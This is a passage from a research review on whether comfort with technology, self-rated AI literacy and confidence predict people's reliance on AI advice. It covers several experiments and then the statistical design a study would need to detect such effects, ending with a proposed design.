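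Affinity made almost no difference to the chance of switching (coefficient −0.042, standard error 0.120). The article's other results imply that the chance fell by less than one percentage point for each point on the six-point affinity scale, with a plausible range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. People at the top and bottom of the scale might still differ noticeably, but there is no sign of a difference in either direction.

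The analysis may understate the effect of affinity because it also controls for two scales of attitudes to AI, so the coefficient for affinity reflects differences between people with the same attitudes. If people who enjoy technology follow AI because they also like it, that part of the effect would appear under attitudes instead. Positive attitudes to AI had a coefficient of 0.232, or about 4 percentage points for each point on their scale, but this was not statistically significant either.

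People in this experiment differed widely in how often they followed the AI. In the model's estimates, someone one standard deviation above the middle of the group would switch in about 70% of disagreements, and someone one standard deviation below in about 20%. Affinity does not explain these differences, which came from something else about the people or from how they understood the task.

The subject mattered much more. Participants switched in 54% of disagreements about heart disease and 38% of those about football. This counts against the idea that medical stakes alone make people wary of AI. Dermatologists' caution may come from their profession rather than from the medical subject.

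Kornowicz and Thommes also compared people's stated preferences with their reliance on AI advice. Half of the participants chose how the AI's developers should select the information it used. They picked a combination of experts and an algorithm in 48% of choices, experts alone in 32% and an algorithm alone in 20%. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of these methods, and they followed the advice about equally under all three. The advice was identical, so only a preference for one method could have given them a reason to follow it more. A questionnaire about preferred kinds of AI would therefore not have predicted reliance, even though it would have ranked the methods correctly by popularity.

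Researchers often collect affinity scores as a control variable in experiments on other topics, such as training or the design of explanations. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), for example, had participants complete the affinity scale before the task so that the analysis could account for their affinity. Many such experiments may therefore already have the data needed to study comfort and reliance.

### What people say they know about AI

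Self-reported familiarity with AI is closer to the skill that might help someone recognise an AI's mistakes than affinity for technology is, but people can overrate how familiar they are.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people without medical training judged 15 skin images with help from an AI that was right on 12. They disagreed with the AI in 375 of 750 cases and switched to its answer in 200 of these. Neither self-rated familiarity with AI (P = .538) nor self-rated trust in AI (P = .637) helped predict who switched. Each additional point on a five-point scale of familiarity with statistics roughly doubled the odds of switching. The researchers suggest that people who knew little statistics had trouble interpreting the AI's stated confidence, and so ignored or misused it.

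The null result for familiarity is weak evidence because there were only 50 participants and nine possible predictors. The procedure removed predictors one at a time, starting with the least useful, which can keep or drop a variable by chance. The result for statistics also comes from a well-educated group, and nobody checked how much statistics they knew.

A larger experiment found that people who rated themselves as more literate in AI relied on it more. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults whether to approve a budget for a fictional city's flood barriers. Participants read a recommendation from experts, made a decision, and then talked with a chatbot that argued against the experts. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, depending on the chatbot's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected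 it then approved it.

AI literacy was participants' average rating of their own familiarity with seven AI-related items. Participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to end up rejecting the budget (β = .176, P = .008). Based on the model's estimates, if 57% of approvers with average literacy switched to rejecting it, about 66% of approvers with literacy one standard deviation higher and the same trust in the chatbot would switch.

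More literate participants had less trust in the chatbot's competence (β = −.137), and participants with more trust in its competence were more likely to follow its advice (β = .209). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a small negative indirect link between literacy and reliance (−.03). The positive direct link (.176) is much larger. The trust mechanism can't explain this pattern, because it requires trust and reliance to rise together. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. More literate participants may have overrated their ability to judge the chatbot's arguments, or they may have followed its advice strategically without thinking highly of it.

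They may also have been following the argument, or their own doubts about the experts, rather than the AI. Every participant talked with a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have turned against the budget after simply thinking again. The researchers wrote both sides as opinions about an imaginary city, so neither the experts nor the chatbot was right. Literacy predicted a change of mind, which in a real city might have been a mistake or an improvement.

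| Experiment | Self-report | Link with trust | Link with reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and Krämer | Affinity, control beliefs | Positive | Through trust |
| Küper and colleagues | Affinity, control beliefs | Not significant | Not significant |
| *Knowing About Knowing* | Affinity | Not significant | – |
| Kornowicz and Thommes | Affinity | – | Not significant |
| *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* | Familiarity with AI | – | Not significant |
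| Yazan and colleagues | AI literacy | Negative | Positive |

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that reliance on AI did not rise or fall steadily with people's background in it. Those with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

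The usual analysis, which tests only for a straight-line relation, can miss a curve like this. Suppose that people with low, medium and high knowledge follow 30%, 50% and 30% of an AI's wrong answers. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a researcher using this analysis would report that knowledge has no effect. The experiments on affinity tested for straight-line relations and could have missed a similar curve, although nobody has shown that affinity works like knowledge.

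The curve may also fit Yazan and colleagues' result. Their participants averaged 2.26 on a literacy scale from 1 to 5, so most were in the lower part of the range, where more knowledge went with more deference in the nine-country experiment. The two studies' scales differ too much to be sure.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI. This seems to be the opposite of what Yazan and colleagues found, but the two studies differ in both measure and outcome. Tully and her co-authors tested what people knew, whereas the flood-barrier experiment asked them how familiar they felt with AI. A person can feel familiar with AI and do badly on a test, and Yazan and colleagues accept that their scale may partly have measured confidence. The outcomes differ because receptivity is openness to using AI, which is closer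 to an intention than to reliance. Tully and her co-authors' explanation is that people who know little about AI find it magical, and the awe makes them want to use it. Such a person might be keen to try a chatbot and still reject its advice on a flood budget.

Answers to a survey question like "how well do you understand AI?" may combine real knowledge, which might lower someone's interest in using AI, with confidence, which might raise their reliance on it, and a single score can't separate the two.

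### Confidence in one's own answer

Most of the experiments also recorded how sure people were of their first answer, and this predicted reliance more consistently than any measure of comfort. Among Kornowicz and Thommes' participants, someone who was 80% sure was about 10 percentage points less likely to switch than someone who was 60% sure. Among the 50 people judging skin images, the same 20-point difference in confidence cut the odds of switching by more than half. More confident dermatologists gave the AI's advice less weight and more often kept their correct answers. Self-confidence also affected reliance in Jessup and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

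We would expect this from the compatibility principle. Confidence in an answer is about the same question, at the same moment, as the decision to keep or change it, while affinity for technology is about all the devices a person has used. But confidence varies from one question to the next, so it is less useful to an employer who wants to know in advance which employees will rely on AI too much.

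A more general kind of self-confidence may strongly predict reliance on AI. In the logic experiment, participants estimated how many of six problems they had got right after seeing the AI's advice. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, while those who judged their score correctly had switched in 53%. Relative AI reliance was .27 among those who overestimated and .58 among those who were accurate. The researchers conclude that people who overrate their competence rely on AI too little.

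Part of this result follows from the study's definition of overestimation. The AI was right on four of the six problems, while participants averaged 57% with its help, so rejecting its advice tended to lower a person's score. Two equally confident people could therefore end up in different groups because one relied on the AI more. For example, if both expected four right answers, the one who rejected good advice and got three would count as overestimating, while the one who took the advice and got four would not.

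Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Participants could click a button to request an AI-written plan. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves, in the AI's information, and in working with generative AI on that event. The last rating is close to a measure of comfort with AI, but unlike an affinity score, it concerns a particular task.

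People's confidence in working with AI correlated .77 with their confidence in its information, so the researchers merged the two ratings. Using either one alone gave much the same results. Participants requested advice more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. This supports the access mechanism, if "comfort" means confidence about AI and the task at hand. The study can't show whether ease of working with AI matters apart from believing its output, because the two ratings were so closely correlated.

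Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each AI plan. People who obtained or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice that the step was missing. Greater confidence in AI thus led people towards incomplete advice, though the finding doesn't establish that the most confident people were the worst at noticing the missing step.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This is a problem for experiments that measure trust or AI literacy after the task, as Küper and colleagues did for trust and Yazan and colleagues did for both. If following an AI's advice makes people feel more capable with it, that feeling can correlate with following the advice even when it didn't influence the decision. Affinity is probably less affected,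 since a few minutes with a chatbot should not change how much someone enjoys exploring devices.

### Telling good advice from bad

Under the skill mechanism, people who are comfortable with technology reject more of an AI's wrong answers than other people do, but no more of its right ones. An experiment can detect this only if some participants can tell right answers from wrong ones, and in several of these experiments there is little sign that anyone could.

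When the AI disagreed with them, the 50 people judging skin images switched to its answer about 53% of the time, whether it was right (154 of 289 disagreements) or wrong (46 of 86). Kornowicz and Thommes' participants also did about as well as if they had chosen at random which disagreements to switch in, at the same overall rate. They were right in 50.0% of the disagreements about heart disease, compared with 50.2% for random switching, and in 45.6% of those about football, compared with 45.2%.

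A new analysis of the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Each of their 240 participants judged 16 listings, and about 64% of the decisions were right. If participants differed only in luck, their scores would have a standard deviation of about √(.64 × .36 ÷ 16) = .12, and the actual figure was .115. Luck alone could therefore explain why some participants scored much higher than others, and no questionnaire can predict luck. Participants may still have differed in how often they agreed with the AI without differing much in accuracy, because agreeing more often gains some right answers and loses others.

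The logic experiment calls for similar caution. Half of the participants received a tutorial between two sets of six problems. Among those who had underestimated their score on the first set, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, while among those who had overestimated theirs, it rose from 46% to 51%. The researchers interpret the fall as a harmful effect of the tutorial. But people who underestimate their score have often just had a lucky one, so their next score would tend to be lower anyway. The gap between the two groups shrank from 27 percentage points to 4, which is roughly what would happen if most of the original gap had been chance.

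People who were comfortable with technology had little chance to use any technical skill they had in these tasks. The AI usually gave a simple verdict, such as "malignant" or "overpriced", sometimes with a confidence score or a short explanation. Knowing computers well would not help someone spot a wrong verdict on a mole, though it might help them suspect that a chatbot had invented a court case. The null results for affinity are therefore better evidence about tasks that depend on subject knowledge than about everyday work with chatbots, where some errors follow a recognisable pattern.

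These results also concern comfort as a predictor, not as a moderator. The dermatology, skin-image, heart-disease and football, and used-car analyses do not report an interaction between comfort and the AI's accuracy, and the flood-barrier experiment could not have tested for one because its chatbot was neither right nor wrong. The skin-image study counted switches to wrong answers separately when comparing ways of displaying the AI's confidence, but analysed all switches together when examining familiarity with AI.

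Kornowicz and Thommes found that each additional year of age lowered the chance of switching by 0.36 percentage points. In the skin-image study, older participants were more likely to switch, but only six participants were over 35, so the opposite result may mean little. Both analyses entered age alongside affinity or familiarity, so they show whether age matters among people with equal scores, but not whether comfort with technology matters more at 70 than at 25.

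In the used-car experiment, some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, and others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The extra detail raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Using an interaction test, Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the display's effect on following advice depended on whether the AI was right (P = .908). The display made people more likely to follow the AI without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, much as trust did among the dermatologists.

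Mishra and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but used the answers only as a control. They do not report testing whether people familiar with AI were less easily swayed by the detailed display or caught more of the AI's errors.

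## What a study needs to show that comfort changes reliance

To find out whether people who are comfortable with technology are better at choosing when to follow an AI, researchers have to compare how comfort affects people's likelihood of following correct advice with how it affects their likelihood of following wrong advice. They need precise measures, a sample that includes people who are uncomfortable with technology, and often far more participants than usual.

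### Predictor and moderator in one equation

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people switch to an AI's answer separately for right and wrong advice. A simple model of the chance that someone switches in a disagreement is:

following = b0 + b1(advice correct) + b2(comfort) + b3(advice correct × comfort)

The invented numbers below show what the model estimates.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Gap |
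|---|---|---|---|
| Less comfortable people follow | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| More comfortable people follow | 36% | 76% | 40 points |
| Effect of comfort | −4 points | +16 points | 20 points |

The average effect of comfort, b2, is (−4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 6 points, so comfort is a predictor. The interaction, b3, is 16 − (−4) = 20 points, so comfort is also a moderator. The average rate of following advice, b0, is 53%, and the average gap in that rate between right and wrong advice, b1, is 30 points.

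b3 can be positive even when comfort increases overreliance. If comfort raised the rate at which people followed right advice by 20 points and wrong advice by 10 points, b3 would be 10, but comfortable people would accept more wrong answers than less comfortable people. Researchers therefore need to report the effect of comfort on following each kind of advice, as well as the interaction.

The meaning of b2 also depends on how researchers code the advice. If they code wrong advice as −½ and right advice as +½, b2 is the average effect of comfort. If they use 0 and 1, as many do, b2 is the effect of comfort when the advice is wrong. The same table then gives a b2 of −4 instead of 6, so two teams could report opposite effects from identical data.

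Whether someone follows advice is a yes-or-no outcome, which researchers usually analyse with a logistic model. That model measures effects in odds rather than percentage points, which can also change the interaction. Suppose comfort raises following from 50% to 60% for wrong advice and from 80% to 86% for right advice. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.5 in both cases, so b3 is close to zero in odds but −4 in percentage points. Percentage points are the better guide to how many wrong answers people accept.

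### The cost of imprecise measures

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If comfort and reliance truly correlate .30, but the measures have reliabilities of .5 and .6, researchers will observe a correlation of about .30 × √(.5 × .6) = .16. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result (80% power), a study needs about 85 people for a correlation of .30 and about 290 for .16, more than three times as many.

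Reliabilities this low are plausible. In a survey of 382 undergraduates, *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) reports a reliability of .92 for a five-item scale of beliefs about the value of AI, but .66 for a seven-item scale of earlier experience with it. A single question about comfort could easily be less reliable. The reliability of a switching rate depends on how many disagreements each person faces. If people's true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is about .6 with eight disagreements per person and only .36 with three. Adding questions to the task can therefore help as much as adding people.

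Measurement error can harm estimates of interactions even more. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a set of simulations from a Cambridge brain research unit, shows that multiplying two noisy variables amplifies the noise. This would be a serious problem for a study of how comfort interacts with self-rated trust. The problem is smaller for the interaction between comfort and advice correctness, because the experimenter sets correctness and knows it exactly.

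### Why an interaction can need 16 times the sample

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Andrew Gelman (2018) considers an experiment that divides people equally among four cells. Here the cells would be comfortable and less comfortable people, given either right or wrong advice. An average effect compares two halves of the sample, and its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation within a cell and N is the number of people. The interaction compares two differences, each based on half the sample, and its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

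Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned both the detailed display and the explanations in their used-car experiment. The standard error was .073 for the effect of the display and about twice as large, .148, for its interaction with explanations.

If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people. Many advice experiments, including the dermatologist study, have 200 to 250 participants. Split into four equal cells, such a sample has 80% power only if the comfort effect is at least about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. An interaction half that size would need 3,200 to 4,000 people for the same power.

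Without the extra people, the study's power to detect the interaction is about 10%. Gelman calculates that the few estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true effect. A surprisingly large interaction in a small study is therefore probably an overestimate.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the average effect. In Gelman's 2023 post explaining the rule, an interaction as large as the average effect needs 4 times the sample, and one twice as large needs no increase. In the invented table, b3 is more than three times b2, so the interaction would be easier to detect than the average effect. If comfort comes mainly with skill at spotting errors, large interactions like this are possible. If it mainly raises trust, b3 may be near zero and very hard to pin down. (*Interaction analyses* (2019) gives 4 times for a half-size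 interaction and 16 times for a quarter-size one, because it defines the size of an interaction differently.)

Most advice experiments also show each person both right and wrong advice. The Cambridge simulations found that an interaction is easier to detect when one of its variables changes within each person. Someone who follows almost all advice adds noise to the estimate of comfort's average effect, but this habit cancels out when researchers subtract how often the person follows wrong advice from how often they follow right advice.

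How much this helps depends on how widely people differ in their overall tendency to follow the AI. In an example study of 240 people, half of them comfortable with technology, each person disagrees with the AI's advice 16 times, and the advice is right in eight of those cases. If everyone has the same overall tendency to follow the AI, the standard error is about 1.6 points for b2 and still twice that, 3.2 points, for b3. If people's overall rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, both standard errors are about 3 points. Detecting an interaction half the size of b2 then takes 4 times the sample needed for b2 rather than 16 times, which is still more than most studies have.

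Some researchers check each kind of advice separately instead of testing the interaction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, warns that people very often declare an interaction when one effect is significant and the other is not. Mishra and colleagues tested the interaction and found no clear difference between the effects of explanations on following right and wrong advice. Explanations raised following from 69.9% to 74.6% when the AI was right (P = .007) and from 60.0% to 62.3% when it was wrong (P = .515), so the two increases differed by just 2.4 points. Separate tests alone could have misled the researchers into concluding that explanations increase following only when the AI is right.

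### Samples, timing, splits and selective reporting

Online samples may contain too few people who are uncomfortable with technology. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares late-2024 surveys of 1,510 Americans from the research platform Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative sample. In the Prolific group, 16% reported no experience with AI, compared with 48% of the representative group.

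If a sample is missing one end of the comfort scale, correlations shrink. This is range restriction. When *u* is the spread of comfort in the sample divided by its spread in the population, a true correlation *r* becomes:

Restricted correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Halving the spread reduces a correlation of .30 to about .16 and raises the number of people needed from 85 to about 325. It also makes the questionnaire less reliable, because the errors stay the same size while the real differences between people shrink. A scale with a reliability of .90 in the population would have a reliability of about .69 in this sample.

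Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether scores bunch near the top and whether their standard deviation is smaller than in the general population. A high average alone is not enough evidence. The Prolific group reported interacting with AI more often on average than the representative group, but its answers varied about as much (standard deviations of 1.74 and 1.70). A sample that varies as much as the general population may still have too few low scorers to show an effect that occurs mainly among them.

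In *Accessibility and generalizability*, Munger, Gopal and colleagues repeated two social media experiments, adding questions on digital literacy to see whether the effects varied with it. In one of the two, the effect differed by age and digital literacy. They conclude that researchers who suspect such differences should not recruit from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

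Asking about comfort after the task creates a different problem, because the task can change the answer, as it can for trust and AI literacy. If the experimenter randomly assigned how accurate the AI was for each person, this is easy to check by testing whether comfort scores depend on that accuracy. If they do, the task has influenced them. Mishra and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about familiarity with AI before the task.

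A median split divides people into "high" and "low" comfort at the middle score. It puts two people with nearly the same score in opposite groups, and treats the most anxious person in the sample the same as someone just below the middle. For bell-shaped scores, this reduces a correlation of .30 to about .24 and raises the sample needed to detect it from 85 people to about 135. The median also depends on the sample, so the "low" group in an online study might count as "high" in a national one. A result is suspect if it disappears when researchers move the cut slightly or use the full scale. Data Colada lists median splits among the ways researchers turn a disappointing result into a significant one.

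Testing many traits and reporting one also produces false findings. If a study tests five unrelated traits and none of them matters, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − .95⁵, or 23%. If it also tests each trait's interaction with advice correctness, the chance is about 40%. Readers can look for scales that appear in the questionnaire but not in the results, and for a single result with a P value just below .05 that the researchers had not predicted in a published plan. Gelman is especially wary of interactions that researchers turn to after failing to find the main effect they expected.

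### Age, education and skill

Researchers can't assign people to be comfortable with technology, so a difference in reliance between comfortable people and others may have another cause. Younger people may be more comfortable and also more willing to change their minds. Education may raise comfort and also help people judge an argument. People who are good at the task may reject wrong advice because they know the answer, however comfortable they are with technology.

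The usual remedy is to add these variables to the model, but adding them as main effects corrects only b2. If educated people are better at spotting wrong advice, education interacts with correctness, and b3 will reflect that interaction unless the model includes it too. The same applies to age and skill.

Controlling for a variable also works only as well as researchers measure it. If skill correlates .5 with comfort and .4 with the ability to tell good advice from bad, comfort will correlate .20 with that ability even if it has no effect on it. Controlling for a perfect measure of skill would remove the whole correlation, but controlling for one with a reliability of .6 leaves about .09. A larger sample makes this worse because the leftover correlation is more likely to be statistically significant.

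Studies often measure skill poorly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that researchers mostly measured users' expertise by asking them about it. A better measure is how many questions each person gets right before seeing any advice.

A study can also control for too much. If comfort leads people to use software more, and they learn to recognise its errors by using it, then skill is one of the ways comfort affects reliance. Controlling for skill would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. A study should report results both with and without this control, because the results with it leave out any effect that comfort has through skill.

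Random assignment would control for all these variables at once, including unmeasured ones. Researchers could offer a random half of participants a few weeks of help with everyday devices, then compare how the two groups use AI advice. The help would probably teach skills as well as build comfort, so even this experiment could not fully separate the effects of the two.

### What a null result can exclude

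A result that is not statistically significant may mean that comfort has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. A confidence interval helps distinguish the two by giving the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tests whether the stakes changed the effect of AI advice on accuracy. At one level of stakes, the advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. The interaction with stakes was 1.5 points (standard error 2.7, P = .576), with a 95% interval from about −3.8 to 6.8 points. This interval rules out that changing the stakes removed half the loss in accuracy, but not that it removed a third.

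Mishra and colleagues calculated that their study had 80% power to detect a main effect of 3.70 points, and they treat smaller differences as bounds on the size of the effect. But to rule out larger effects, a study needs an interval that excludes them. Their display raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant, and the interval around this estimate reaches about 5 points, so the true effect could be larger than 3.70 points.

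Their result for familiarity with AI is also compatible with a large reduction in overreliance, although it looks like a fairly precise null result. People one standard deviation higher in familiarity had 1.05 times the odds of a correct decision, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.14. In percentage points, the interval runs from roughly 0.6 lower to 2.9 higher. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the cars, so if familiarity made people 10 points less likely to follow wrong advice and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points, which is inside the interval.

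An equivalence test allows researchers to conclude that an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect they would care about, such as 5 points in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5, they can reject any larger effect at the usual 5% level. An estimate of 1 point passes with a standard error of 1.5, because its interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, but fails with a standard error of 3, because the interval then reaches 5.9. Choosing the limits is a practical judgement, and the test provides very little evidence if researchers choose them after seeing the data.

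### A workable design

A study that avoids these problems could recruit 1,000 adults from a nationally representative panel, with equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the population in comfort with technology. A week before the task, participants would complete one comfort scale with a reliability of about .90 and give their age and education.

Each person would then answer 40 yes-or-no questions, see a chatbot's answer to each with a short argument and a source, and answer again. They would earn money for each correct final answer. The researchers would choose questions that people get right about 60% of the time on their own. For each participant, a computer would randomly select 24 questions to receive right advice and 16 to receive wrong advice, so that wrong advice doesn't always fall on the hardest questions. People would first get about 40% of the 24 wrong and 60%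 of the 16 right, so each person would disagree with the chatbot about ten times when it is right and about ten times when it is wrong.

Half of the wrong answers would cite a source that doesn't exist, which people might be more likely to suspect if they have experience with chatbots. The other half would contain errors that people could recognize only if they knew the subject. The program would record both answers and whether the person opened the source, since Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking this kind of checking.

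Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish their analysis plan. It would use the equation above, with comfort as a continuous score and b3 as the main result. Age, education and the number of correct first answers would each have their own interaction with advice correctness, and a second version would leave out the number of correct first answers. The model would allow questions to differ in difficulty, and people to differ both in how often they follow advice and in how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Ignoring differences in this ability would make b3 look more certain than it is.

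If people's true ability to tell right advice from wrong has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the controls account for a quarter of the variation in comfort, the standard error of b3 would be about 1 point per standard deviation of comfort. The study would have roughly 80% power to detect an interaction of 3 points, and about the same chance of showing that b3 lies between −3 and 3 if its true value is zero. In the published plan, the researchers would state both tests and commit to calling the result inconclusive if neither succeeded.
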